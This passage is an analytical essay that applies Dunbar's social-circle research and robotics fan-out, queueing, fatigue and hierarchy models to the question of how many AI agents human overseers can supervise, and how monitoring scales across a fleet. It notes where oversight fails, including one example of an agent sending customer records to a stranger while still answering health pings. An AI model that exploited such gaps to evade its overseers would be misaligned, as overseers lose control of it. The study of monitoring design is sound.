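*Cognitive resource allocation determines the organization of personal networks* (Tamarit, Cuesta and colleagues, 2018) models how the circles could arise. A person has *L* relationships and a total amount *S* of time and mental effort to spend on them. The first layer of relationships is the closest group, and each later layer contains only the people whom the next circle adds. A tie in layer *k* takes *s*ₖ of the person's time and effort, and closer ties take more.

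*L* ties can be divided among the layers in many ways that use the same budget. The model uses the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the least biased one with the right average number of ties and the right average cost. The expected number of ties in layer *k* is then proportional to e^(−μ·sₖ), where μ depends on the average budget per tie, S/L. If the cost falls by one unit from each layer to the next, each layer has e^μ times as many ties as the one before it. A ratio of 3 between layers corresponds to μ ≈ 1.1.

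The usual circles of 5, 15, 50 and 150 correspond to layers of 5, 10, 35 and 100 people. Suppose ties in these layers cost 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. The whole network then costs

5×4 + 10×3 + 35×2 + 100×1 = 220 units.

With the same budget, a person could keep at most 220 ties, all of the kind that requires the least. At 88 ties, each would get 2.5 units, the average requirement of the four kinds, and the layers would be equally full. With fewer than 88 ties, μ becomes negative and the pattern reverses, so the person has more close friends than acquaintances. At 55, every tie could be of the closest kind.

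Tamarit and colleagues give the same thresholds of 88 and 220. They describe the decrease in costs as arbitrary, but it affects the thresholds, which would be 106 and 185 with costs of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The model also takes the number of ties and the budget as given, so it explains how 150 relationships might divide into circles but not why there should be 150.

Its more interesting prediction is the reversed pattern, which Tamarit and colleagues looked for among people with few potential friends. They compared 84 university students in the Middle East, who rated how close they were to one another, with 95 immigrants from four communities in Catalonia, who each named 30 people and rated them. About 98% of the students had the usual pattern, with each layer on average 2.7 times as large as the one before. Most of the immigrants had the reversed pattern, including 96% of the Bulgarians, whose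 local community had only about 80 members. (The paper gives 75% for all the immigrants, but its figures for the four communities average 84%.)

The limit of 30 names may account for some of this difference. A person with layers of 5, 10, 35 and 100 who named only the closest 30 people would report 5, 10 and 15, and nobody further out. The fitting method would then give a negative μ, even though the reported layers grow outwards. However, the limit alone does not explain the individual cases that the paper shows. One Bulgarian reported layers of 15, 6, 5, 4 and 0, which shrink from the start. That person may have had mostly close friends, or may have rated people as closer than they were.

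### The dispute over the number

Critics have attacked both the theory behind Dunbar's number and the statistics. In *Dunbar's number*, de Ruiter, Weston and Lyon (2011) leave open whether neocortex size limits the groups of other primates but reject it as the main explanation for human ones. They compare group sizes and kinship terms across cultures and argue that people handle social information with more than their brains. For example, people can use a kinship system to work out how to treat a distant cousin with whom they have no history. If tools and institutions handle some of this information, brain size alone can't determine the limit on human group size.

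Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the primate analysis with newer data. They also accounted for shared ancestry, which makes related species similar, so that two macaque species are not independent pieces of evidence. They extrapolated to humans from several brain measures, using Bayesian models and generalized least squares.

| Brain measure | Species | Bayesian estimate (95% interval) | Least-squares estimate (95% interval) |
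|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, with the rest of the brain as a separate variable | 71 | 69 (4–292) | 16 (2–128) |
| Neocortex ratio | 71 | 109 (5–520) | 42 (5–336) |
| Brain weight and body weight | 142 | 80 (4–330) | 24 (3–176) |
| Brain volume and body weight | 126 | 79 (4–335) | 24 (3–178) |

The paper's summary gives intervals of 4–520 and 2–336, which combine the lowest and highest bounds from different rows. The individual intervals are nearly as wide. The analysis shows that primate data are compatible with almost any human group size from a handful to several hundred. All but one of the intervals contain 150, so it does not show that Dunbar's number is wrong. Dunbar's interval of 100 to 231 was much narrower, probably because it reflected only the uncertainty in the fitted line, whereas the Bayesian intervals also allow for how far a single species can fall from that line.

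Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts*, replied that least squares was the wrong method because errors in the measured brain sizes flatten its slope. He says that least squares predicts a group of 71 from the same data, while reduced major axis regression, his original method, predicts 158. He adds that primates fall into four "grades", each with its own regression line, and that a single line through all of them is too shallow.

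Dunbar is right about least squares, but reduced major axis regression can be wrong in the other direction. This method assumes that the scatter comes from both variables in proportion to their spread, but most of it probably comes from group size, which varies much more within a species than brain volume does. In that case the slope is too steep, and the better estimate is between 71 and 158. In 1993 Dunbar reported that the choice of regression made little difference. He also doesn't address the width of the intervals in his reply, which was the critics' main point.

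His better argument is that 150 refers to meaningful relationships, not acquaintances, and no longer rests on the primate regression alone. Studies of Christmas cards, phone calls and military units provide evidence that doesn't depend on brain measurements. But those studies have their own weaknesses, and researchers can often find a figure near 150 because they can choose among several social circles and kinds of group.

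The two sides have not resolved their disagreement since. Lind and Lindenfors soon restated their case in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, pointing out that the number is more popular with managers and software developers than with scientists. Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, blamed most disputes about the evolution of large brains on conceptual errors and unsuitable statistics. *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* defends 150 on different grounds, arguing that information flows especially efficiently through a network of that size. A further analysis, which Dunbar published in July 2026, found that larger bodies evolved before larger brains in some primate lineages. Neuroscience News' *Study Supports and Expands the Primate Brain Lag Hypothesis* (2026) describes the field as still divided, with navigation, toolmaking and changes in climate as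 rival explanations for large brains.

Variation between people is less controversial. According to *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers*, follow-up research has found wide variation around the average size of every circle. Even if the average were exactly 150, it would be a poor guide to how many relationships a particular person can keep.

### Where the limit meets the scaling law

If each person can keep only so many relationships, the average number of contacts can't go on rising with group size. The fits by Rocha and colleagues give an average of k = 2C·N^(β−1) contacts in a group of *N*. Setting *k* equal to a personal limit *K* and solving for *N* gives the group size at which the two meet:

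N = (K/2C)^(1/(β−1)).

For offline friendship, where 2C is 0.20 and β − 1 is 0.79, a limit of 150 relationships per person gives a group of about 4,400 people. The same limit gives about 20,000 people for spatial proximity and about 14 billion, more than the world's population, for online friendship.

Beyond that size, contacts per member stay at *K* and the exponent falls to 1. In a group of 10,000, the fit for offline friendship would give 289 contacts per member, or about 1.4 million links in total. A limit of 150 contacts per member would cap the total at 750,000.

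These figures are only illustrative, because group sizes of 4,400 and 20,000 lie far outside most of the data. The result also depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent were about 1.5, as Rocha and colleagues expected from more complete friendship data, and the constant *C* stayed the same, the meeting point would move from 4,400 to about 560,000. Proximity is also a poor basis for the calculation, since people can stand near a stranger without maintaining a relationship.

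The curve would probably bend well before the average reached 150, because the most sociable members would hit their limits while others still had room. Family and friends outside the group also take up part of each person's capacity. If half of a person's 150 relationships were outside the group, the limit within it would be 75, and the fit for offline friendship would reach that number at about 1,800 people.

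There is slight evidence of such a bend in workplaces. Dunbar reported in 1993 that the sociologist James Coleman had found print workers in larger shops more likely to have friends at work, but only up to a size of about 90 to 150 employees. Coleman thought this was because a worker can come into contact with only so many people in a shop, which is a limit on opportunity more than on memory. The finding only weakly supports a limit on the number of friends, because the data included few large shops and the likelihood of having friends at work can't rise past 100%.

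The phone studies seem to conflict on whether people have spare capacity. Miritello and colleagues found that people kept a nearly constant number of active ties, while the Portuguese records showed that people in larger cities had more contacts each. Both can be true if a person's number of ties is stable over several months at a level that depends on where they live. The city study also counted contacts who had dropped away during its 409 days. Using the same kind of count, Miritello and colleagues found that about half of the contacts recorded over seven months were new. City residents could therefore have longer contact lists partly because they replace contacts faster, rather than because they keep more relationships at once.

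### Finite time and attention

*Social Physics* (2026) treats the sizes of the circles, and whether they apply to everyone, as unsettled. It considers the broader finding that relationships compete for limited time and attention robust. The dispute over primate brains does not undermine this finding. Closer relationships take more time, so people have fewer of them.

Close relationships can take far more time than distant ones. Tamarit, Sánchez and Cuesta (2022), in *Beyond Dunbar circles*, cite research in which people gave about 40% of their social time to their closest circle, 20% to the next layer and 40% to everyone else. If those layers contain 5, 10 and 135 people, each of the closest five receives 8% of the time, each of the next ten 2%, and each of the others about 0.3%. For someone who spends 20 hours a week with other people, that is about an hour and a half for a close friend,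 24 minutes for someone in the next layer and less than four minutes for an outer contact. Adding one more close friend would take as much time as 27 outer contacts receive.

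## Models of how many agents one overseer can handle

### How an oversight link differs from a social tie

A person should be able to sustain more oversight links than friendships, for two reasons. An oversight link runs one way, so only the overseer's capacity limits it, while a friendship needs room in both people's lives. An oversight link also doesn't fade from neglect as a friendship does, since the agent stays assigned to its overseer. This second difference helps less than it seems to, because an overseer who hasn't checked on an agent for a month may have no idea what it is doing.

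Unlike a friendship, an oversight link can also be handed to someone else. For example, an overseer can pass 20 agents to a colleague at the end of a shift. The limit therefore applies to the number of agents a person checks at one time. Whoever takes over has to learn what each agent is working on, so frequent handovers use up some of the time they save.

People have to get to know each friend separately, but a company can run 100 copies of the same agent. An overseer who has learned how one copy tends to fail knows something about all of them, and can sometimes correct all 100 with one change to their instructions. But the overseer still has to find out what each copy did. Copies can also fail at the same moment for the same reason, leaving the overseer with many failures to handle at once.

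The main reason to expect a lower limit is that most friendships survive a forgotten birthday, while an oversight link fails the first time a serious fault gets past the overseer, even after a thousand correct checks. More accurate agents don't necessarily make the job easier. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can become harder to verify. A larger volume of work can also cancel out gains in accuracy. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

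Nobody seems to have measured how large these effects are. The models below start instead from the time and attention that each agent takes.

### Fan-out

Roboticists have worked on this problem since the early 2000s. They call the number of robots that one operator can keep working effectively at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, consider a robot that works well for a while after each instruction and then gets worse. Its *neglect time*, NT, is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable level. The operator then spends an *interaction time*, IT, getting it back on course. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the operator's head.) Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to

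IT / (IT + NT).

The shares can add up to no more than 1, so the largest number of identical robots is

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose an AI agent works acceptably for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention. Fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. After helping the first agent, the overseer has 20 minutes before that agent needs help again, which is just enough time to help five others. If the overseer also needs a minute to recall what each agent was doing, the interaction time becomes five minutes and fan-out drops to 20/5 + 1 = 5.

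In a 40-hour week, each of the original six agents would take six hours and 40 minutes of the overseer's time, while an outer social contact receives only a few minutes. An overseer who divided the same week equally among 150 agents would have 16 minutes for each. That might be enough for agents that rarely need help, but not for the ones in this example.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define the quantity slightly differently. They divide *activity time*, AT, by interaction time:

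FO = AT / IT, where AT = O·IT + NT.

Activity time runs from an instruction until the robot stops making progress or receives another instruction. *O* is the share of interaction time during which the robot keeps working. A car moves while its driver steers, so *O* = 1 and the two definitions agree. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so *O* = 0 and fan-out is only NT/IT. In the example, this gives five agents instead of six, because this definition doesn't count an agent that has stopped to wait for its overseer. The difference never exceeds one agent, so it matters only when fan-out is small.

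Olsen and Wood changed the definition because neglect time proved hard to measure. They had first recorded how long a robot could run by itself, but people stepped in earlier, either because they foresaw a dead end or didn't trust the robot. Neglect time therefore depends on the overseer as well as the machine. A nervous overseer who checks an agent every 10 minutes gains nothing from its ability to work alone for 20.

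Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows, and one of their tests with simulated robots supported this. This growth could matter greatly for large fleets. Suppose each interaction takes four minutes, plus 12 seconds for each other agent to glance at its status. The table compares fan-out with and without the glances.

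| Neglect time | Fan-out without glances | Fan-out with glances |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 | 5 |
| 200 minutes | 51 | 24 |
| 2,000 minutes | 501 | 91 |

When glances are counted, raising neglect time tenfold, from 200 to 2,000 minutes, allows less than four times as many agents. An overseer of a large fleet would need software to pick out the agents that need attention. Developers who used *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for supervising several coding agents, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them.

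Making agents more independent doesn't always save the overseer time. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and then runs alone for a long time. Writing the instructions could take so long that the robot needs more attention overall. The same could happen with an AI agent that needs a detailed brief. If a better brief raised the neglect time from 20 minutes to 40 but also raised the interaction time from four minutes to ten, fan-out would fall from 6 to 5.

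An agent's accuracy also doesn't determine how much attention it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. If each review took equally long, one person could handle about a third more work from the second system.

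The formula also works for agents with different needs. One overseer can handle them as long as their shares of the overseer's time add up to no more than 1. An agent with four minutes of neglect time and four of interaction time takes half the overseer's time, which leaves room for three of the agents in the first example. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect tolerance this way in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to work out which robot teams one person could manage.

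### Waiting for the overseer

The basic formula gives the overseer a perfect timetable, in which no two agents need help at once and the overseer notices every problem immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't realized that it needs help. In a simulation with 12 people and four drones, including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, and unnoticed problems accounted for most of the waiting. In the example of six agents, an average wait of about three minutes would lower fan-out by 36%, to roughly four, and an average wait of about 16 minutes would lower it by 67%, to roughly two.

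The formula probably treats queues too harshly, because when an agent waits while the overseer helps another, the overseer's time isn't lost and has already been counted as interaction time. Time is lost when the overseer overlooks an idle agent and does nothing else. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) finds that if task lengths vary or the robots differ, the largest manageable team is always at least as big as fan-out, which is nearly the opposite of Cummings and Mitchell's conclusion. They may disagree because Mau asks how many robots fit into a person's time under different schedules, while Cummings and Mitchell subtract the time people waste by not noticing a problem.

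Variation in these times leaves agents waiting even when the overseer is attentive. If the six agents keep the same average neglect and interaction times but individual times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), standard queueing formulas give an average wait of nearly six minutes each time an agent needs help. On average, four agents are working at any moment, compared with five under the perfect timetable.

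An overseer with six agents is also busy about 80% of the time in this calculation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the example takes a sixth of the overseer's time, so the overseer could have at most four agents and stay below 70%. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles wait longer for attention when their operators are busier, so each additional agent also slows the response to the others. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo warn against simply maximizing the number of robots per person, and their simulations suggest that operators may do better with some spare capacity.

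*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats agents' requests for approval from on-call overseers as a queue with random arrivals. If requests arrive faster than the overseers can answer them, the queue grows without limit. Oversight can fail well before that, because an answer is useless once the action can no longer be undone. The framework therefore requires the system to refuse an action if no one can review it in time.

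For a single overseer, the average wait in such a queue is

IT·ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the overseer is busy. Suppose each agent asks for approval every two hours on average and each answer takes four minutes. With 24 agents the overseer is busy 80% of the time, and the average wait is 16 minutes. If people can undo an action only within ten minutes, the overseer can take on 21 agents before the average wait exceeds that. Even then, many individual requests would wait longer than ten minutes. Agents that asked half as often would allow 42, but they would also carry out more actions that nobody had checked.

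The number of requests also depends on what agents do before asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that lack a piece of information, such as the time zone for a sales report. Each agent can search old records for it, ask the person they all share, or continue with other parts of its task. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can stay busy while it waits. But each question may delay an answer to another agent. Wang and colleagues call the added loss from making two tasks share one person the "pairwise price of shared attention". They show that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone always gives the best order for answering questions.

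Their policy takes these pairwise delays into account. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however busy they are, so it shows how agents can waste less of a person's attention, but not how many agents that person can handle before mistakes increase.

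### Agents that depend on one another

The pairwise workload exists even if the agents never affect one another's work. If they do, the overseer also has to follow their interactions. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, use notation from computer science to classify robot control by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*.

- **O(1), constant effort.** The operator draws a search area on a map, and the robots divide it among themselves. The operator's work is the same for five robots as for 500.
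- **O(n), effort in proportion to the number of robots.** The operator sets a route for each robot, and the robots work independently.
- **O(>n), effort that grows faster than the number of robots.** Two robots push a box from different corners. Moving one turns the box, so the operator has to correct the other, and then the first needs attention again.

The fan-out formula describes only O(n) control. Sycara and Lewis expect O(>n) control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots and focus on the other two classes.

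O(1) control could let one overseer command a very large fleet, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking results. A manager can set 1,000 agents to work with one sentence and then have 1,000 results to examine. Checking takes constant effort only if the overseer looks at a fixed-size sample or relies on automatic tests. Sycara and Lewis point out that swarms which coordinate through simple built-in rules are hard to redirect, because their designers fixed the behaviour in advance.

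An older argument about managers, from a 1933 paper by the management consultant V. A. Graicunas, gives much faster growth. Gulick, Urwick and colleagues included the paper in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). A manager with two subordinates, Dick and Harry, has two relationships, one with each of them alone. Each also behaves differently when the other is present, which adds two more, and what each thinks of the other adds another two, for a total of six.

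With *n* subordinates there are *n* direct relationships and n(n−1) cross relationships between subordinates. For the group relationships, Graicunas counted each subordinate once for every possible combination of colleagues who might be present. The other n−1 people can form 2^(n−1) combinations, including the empty one, so this adds n(2^(n−1) − 1). The sum is

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1).

This gives 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six, so adding a sixth subordinate more than doubles the total. If each group and each pair counts only once, the totals fall to 41 for five and 78 for six, but they grow almost as fast.

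Graicunas concluded that managers should have at most five direct subordinates and probably only four. He assumed that one person could follow at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers his formula gives for four subordinates, so the formula doesn't prove his conclusion. He also gave every possible relationship the same weight, even among people who never meet.

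His exception for routine work is more useful here. He argued that when subordinates' tasks don't overlap, the cross and group relationships matter much less, and a manager can supervise more people. His example was a British division commander in the First World War who had six direct subordinates, three of whom led infantry brigades with no regular dealings with one another.

The number of relationships to check depends on which AI agents can affect which others. The table counts each agent once and adds the connections an overseer would have to follow. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next.

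| Agents | Independent (n) | Chain (2n − 1) | All pairs, both directions (n²) | Graicunas's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 100 | 5,210 |
| 20 | 20 | 39 | 400 | 10,486,140 |

The last column is far too pessimistic for most fleets, since nobody needs to examine every possible group of 20 agents. But the difference between the second and fourth columns is realistic, and a company can often choose between them by restricting which agents may message each other.

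The number of agents one overseer can handle could depend on how quickly contacts between agents grow as agents are added. Suppose each agent takes 2% of an overseer's time and each pair of agents in contact takes another 0.5%. The overseer could handle 50 agents that never interact, but only 16 if every agent is in contact with every other. If contacts grew along the line that Rocha and colleagues fitted to spatial proximity, the limit would be 30. That line describes people and other animals, so the figure of 30 is only an illustration.

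### A minimum cost for each link

Neglect times may keep getting longer as AI improves, and the fan-out formula then allows any number of agents. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks what happens if part of the work of supervision never goes away. The September 2026 version of the model concerns managers of people. Each subordinate takes a share *c* of a manager's time, so the largest possible team is S = 1/c. (In the fan-out formula, this share is IT/(IT + NT).) AI tools reduce the routine part of the work:

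c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK).

*K* is the firm's stock of AI that helps with coordination, γ is how effectively it saves managers' time, and c₀ is the share each subordinate takes without AI. The floor, *f*, is the share that remains however good the AI becomes. The largest team is then

S = (1 + γK) / (c₀ + fγK).

As *K* grows, the terms without *K* matter less and *S* approaches 1/f. The table uses Farach's illustrative values, c₀ = 0.3 and γ = 1.

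| Floor f | S at K = 0 | S at K = 10 | S at K = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 36.7 | 337 | none |
| 0.005 | 3.3 | 31.4 | 126 | 200 |
| 0.06 | 3.3 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 16.7 |

At first all three managers benefit from AI. The floor limits their span of control only later, so early gains are a poor guide to the eventual maximum. A firm whose teams grew from three people to 12 might expect the trend to continue when there was room for only four or five more.

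The floor represents important decisions for which nobody can easily try the alternatives first. In Farach's example, AI can draft routine news briefs, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story. Farach assumes that the floor exists and chooses its size; the paper has no data that measure it. Farach also states that applying the same cost per link to a person supervising AI agents would need a separate test. As one test, Farach proposes that firms check whether managers still spend the same time per subordinate on these important decisions after AI has taken over the routine work.

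The floor may not carry over, for two reasons. If 100 copies of an agent face the same choice, one human decision may settle it for all of them. The overseer's time would then depend on the number of decisions rather than the number of links, and adding copies would take hardly any more of it. Farach also accepts that parallel trials that use few resources can replace judgement with computation. Such trials would lower the floor where people can roll back or fork agents, as with agents that write software, but not for agents that send irrecoverable payments.

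Each link might also take more resources to sustain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automation keeps getting cheaper while slow feedback and a shortage of experts make verification more expensive. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models firms in which workers with AI refer difficult problems to experts. In one version, better AI first leads the firm to employ workers with more knowledge, who need less help, so each expert can support more of them. As the AI improves further, the firm employs workers with less knowledge, who need more oversight, so each expert can support fewer. The steady rise in Farach's model therefore depends on the assumption that AI always reduces the attention each subordinate needs.

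### Reviewers who tire

None of these limits accounts for reviewers getting worse at their job during the day. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex, and that this can go on long before any visible failure. Turan (2026) simulates this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A coding agent proposes actions, and an automatic guard scores the risk of each from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions that score below a chosen threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review but gives the reviewer more to read.

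The reviewer's reliability at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% of them at the 45th review, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and varied the share that the guard escalated. The table gives the share at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

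| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking the reviewer about every action was less safe than asking about 64% to 72% of them. If the reviewer never tired, asking about almost every action would be best under Turan's calculation, because Turan weights letting through the most dangerous kind of action 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

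This is a modelling result, as Turan stresses, and no human reviewer took part. Turan chose the slope of 0.02 and the minimum of 0.2, and the pattern follows from assuming that people tire in roughly this way. The high percentages reflect a weak guard and unusually difficult actions, so they don't predict how much danger would get through in a working system. The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. One set had 87 of the 125 actions as safe, and another had only 45.

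The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, the additional low-risk ones would come last and couldn't distract from riskier ones. In this model, escalating everything would then never be worse than escalating less, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions. A company could sort a batch of finished work this way, but not requests from agents that need an answer before they can continue.

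Reviewers in the simulation never recover from fatigue, whereas real reviewers take breaks and rest between workdays. The capacity *C* is also measured in reviews, not agents. A reviewer who starts each day fresh and can do 50 reviews before tiring could handle ten agents that each escalate five actions a day, or 50 agents that each escalate one.

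## Models of how oversight links grow across a whole fleet

A company can use the limit on one overseer to calculate how many overseers it needs, but not to decide how to arrange them. Arrangements differ in the number of links, the load on each overseer and which faults go undetected.

### How many links each design needs

In a hierarchy with a span of ten, 100 overseers check the 1,000 agents, ten more check those 100, and one checks the ten. That makes 111 overseers in three layers. Everyone except the person at the top has exactly one overseer, so there are 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 links. For a span *s* and a fleet whose size *N* is a power of *s*, the number of overseers is

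(N − 1)/(s − 1).

With a span of ten, the layers above the first add only about 11% to the number of links, however large the fleet becomes.

Agents can also check one another. If each has three peer monitors, 1,000 agents need 3,000 links and no separate overseers. The most demanding design assigns someone to watch the exchanges between every pair of agents, and 1,000 agents form N(N − 1)/2 = 499,500 pairs.

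| Design | Links for 1,000 agents | Links for 10,000 agents | Load per overseer at 1,000 agents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 agents | Most faults, for lack of time |
| Hierarchy with a span of ten | 1,110 | 11,110 | 10 agents or overseers | Problems that involve agents in different teams |
| Three peer monitors per agent | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 agents | Faults that the monitors share |
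| Every pair watched | 499,500 | About 50 million | 4,500 pairs, if 111 overseers divide the work | Harm that shows only across three or more agents |

With ten times as many agents, the first three designs need ten times as many links, while watching every pair takes about 100 times as many.

Under the scaling laws that Rocha and colleagues fitted to social networks, 1,000 agents would have about 2,000 links (online friendship), 16,000 (spatial proximity) or 23,000 (offline friendship). At 10,000 agents, the totals would be about 33,000, 530,000 and 1.4 million. The online friendship law starts out close to the link counts for the hierarchy and the peer monitors, but this is a coincidence, because an agent doesn't need more checkers just because the fleet has grown.

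### Hierarchies and control loss

Additional layers add few links, but they place the agents further from the person at the top. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this distance to explain why firms can't grow without limit. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is *p* at each step and there are *n* steps from top to bottom, the share of the top person's intentions carried out at the bottom is p^n. At 90% per step, three layers of overseers leave 0.9³, or 73%. The same arithmetic applies to reports of faults passed up the hierarchy.

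*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length Williamson's two reasons for the loss. The first is that messages change as people pass them on. In experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. The second is that managers have limited capacity, so one who is already fully occupied can take in information about new units only by giving up detail about the old ones.

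Companies can reduce the number of layers by giving each overseer more to check. The table shows the result for 1,000 agents if every step keeps 90%.

| Span of control | Layers of overseers | Overseers | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 251 | 59% |
| 10 | 3 | 111 | 73% |
| 32 | 2 | 33 | 81% |

The table favours wide spans only because it holds the 90% fixed. An overseer with five subordinates has twice as much time for each as one with ten, and should lose less. The narrow hierarchy would have to keep about 94% at each step to match the middle row's 73%. Nobody knows whether it would, since the 90% is only an illustration.

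Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that losses need not accumulate like this, because effective monitoring can correct errors along the chain, so a firm could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true, but a receiver who doubts a copy can often go back to the original, and this is much easier with software than with staff. A computer can pass an agent's log up three layers unchanged, and the person at the top can open the log directly.

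Garbled messages should therefore cause less control loss in a fleet of AI agents than in a firm, but limited capacity still causes some. If each of 1,000 agents produces one page a day, nobody at the top can read it all, so a person or a system has to summarize the pages, and the summary may leave out something important.

Bad summaries can also lead to worse questions. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a superior who relies on a subordinate's reports to decide what to ask for next. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds of decisions. An earlier version of their model produced no collapses. They appeared only after the researchers raised request quality to the power of 1.2, on the assumption that poor requests lead to disproportionately poor answers. The simulation describes a way oversight can fail, but it can't show how likely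 that is.

Most faults don't have to reach the top, because the overseer in the first layer can stop the agent. The exceptions are problems that no first-layer overseer can see in full. Of the 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 agents, only 4,500 have the same direct overseer. Another 45,000 share an overseer in the second layer, and the remaining 450,000, or 90%, share only the person at the top. Suppose two agents in different branches cause harm that nobody can recognize without evidence about both. If each layer passes on 90% of the evidence and the losses are independent, each half of the evidence reaches the person at the top with a probability of 0.73, and both halves do with a probability of 0.73², or 53%.

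A company can reduce this problem by placing agents that work together under the same overseer, but not if the agents choose their partners as they go.

### Agents that monitor one another

Computer scientists have long had to keep track of which machines in a large group are still running. In the traditional method, every machine regularly sends a signal, or heartbeat, to every other, and the others declare it dead when the signals stop. A group of 1,000 sends 999,000 heartbeats per round this way. Das, Gupta and Motivala, in *SWIM* (2002), replaced the heartbeats with random checks:

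1. In each round, every member picks another at random and sends it a short message, called a ping.
2. If no reply arrives in time, the member asks a few others to ping the same target, in case the fault lies in the connection.
3. If they get no reply either, the member marks the target as suspect and passes this on to the group.
4. The group removes the suspect unless it responds before a deadline.

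Each member sends one ping per round, plus a few more when something seems wrong, so its load doesn't depend on group size. The average time until someone first notices a failure doesn't depend on group size either. In a large group, the chance that no member pings a given target in one round is about 1/e, or 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The average time until that happens is 1/0.63, or about 1.6 rounds, whether the group has 1,000 members or 100,000. *Lifeguard* (2017), which extends the protocol, adds that the time for news of a failure to reach everyone grows only with the logarithm of group size.

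This is the most attractive scaling of any design here, but a ping checks only whether a machine responds, which is very easy to establish. An AI agent that is sending customer records to a stranger can answer every ping on time. A faulty checker can also cause errors. Das and colleagues found that a slow member that loses many messages may report several healthy members as dead, which is why the group first treats them as suspects.

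Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview, a system that can detect misconduct. Each computer logs its messages and can't secretly alter the log. Other computers, its witnesses, obtain the log and replay it on a reference copy of the software. If the copy sends a different message, the witnesses can prove the fault to others.

If the system has to detect every instance of observable misconduct, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limited the system to hundreds of computers. If detecting misconduct with high probability is enough, the growth is only logarithmic.

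The number of monitors each agent needs can grow with the logarithm of fleet size. Suppose 10% of a fleet's agents are unreliable as monitors, and monitors are assigned at random. With three monitors each, one agent in 1,000 has only unreliable ones, so a fleet of 1,000 contains one such agent on average. With five monitors each, the expected number falls to 0.01. Keeping it at 0.01 takes six monitors per agent in a fleet of 10,000 and eight in a fleet of a million. The total number of oversight links rises from 5,000 at 1,000 agents to 60,000 at 10,000, slightly faster than the fleet itself.

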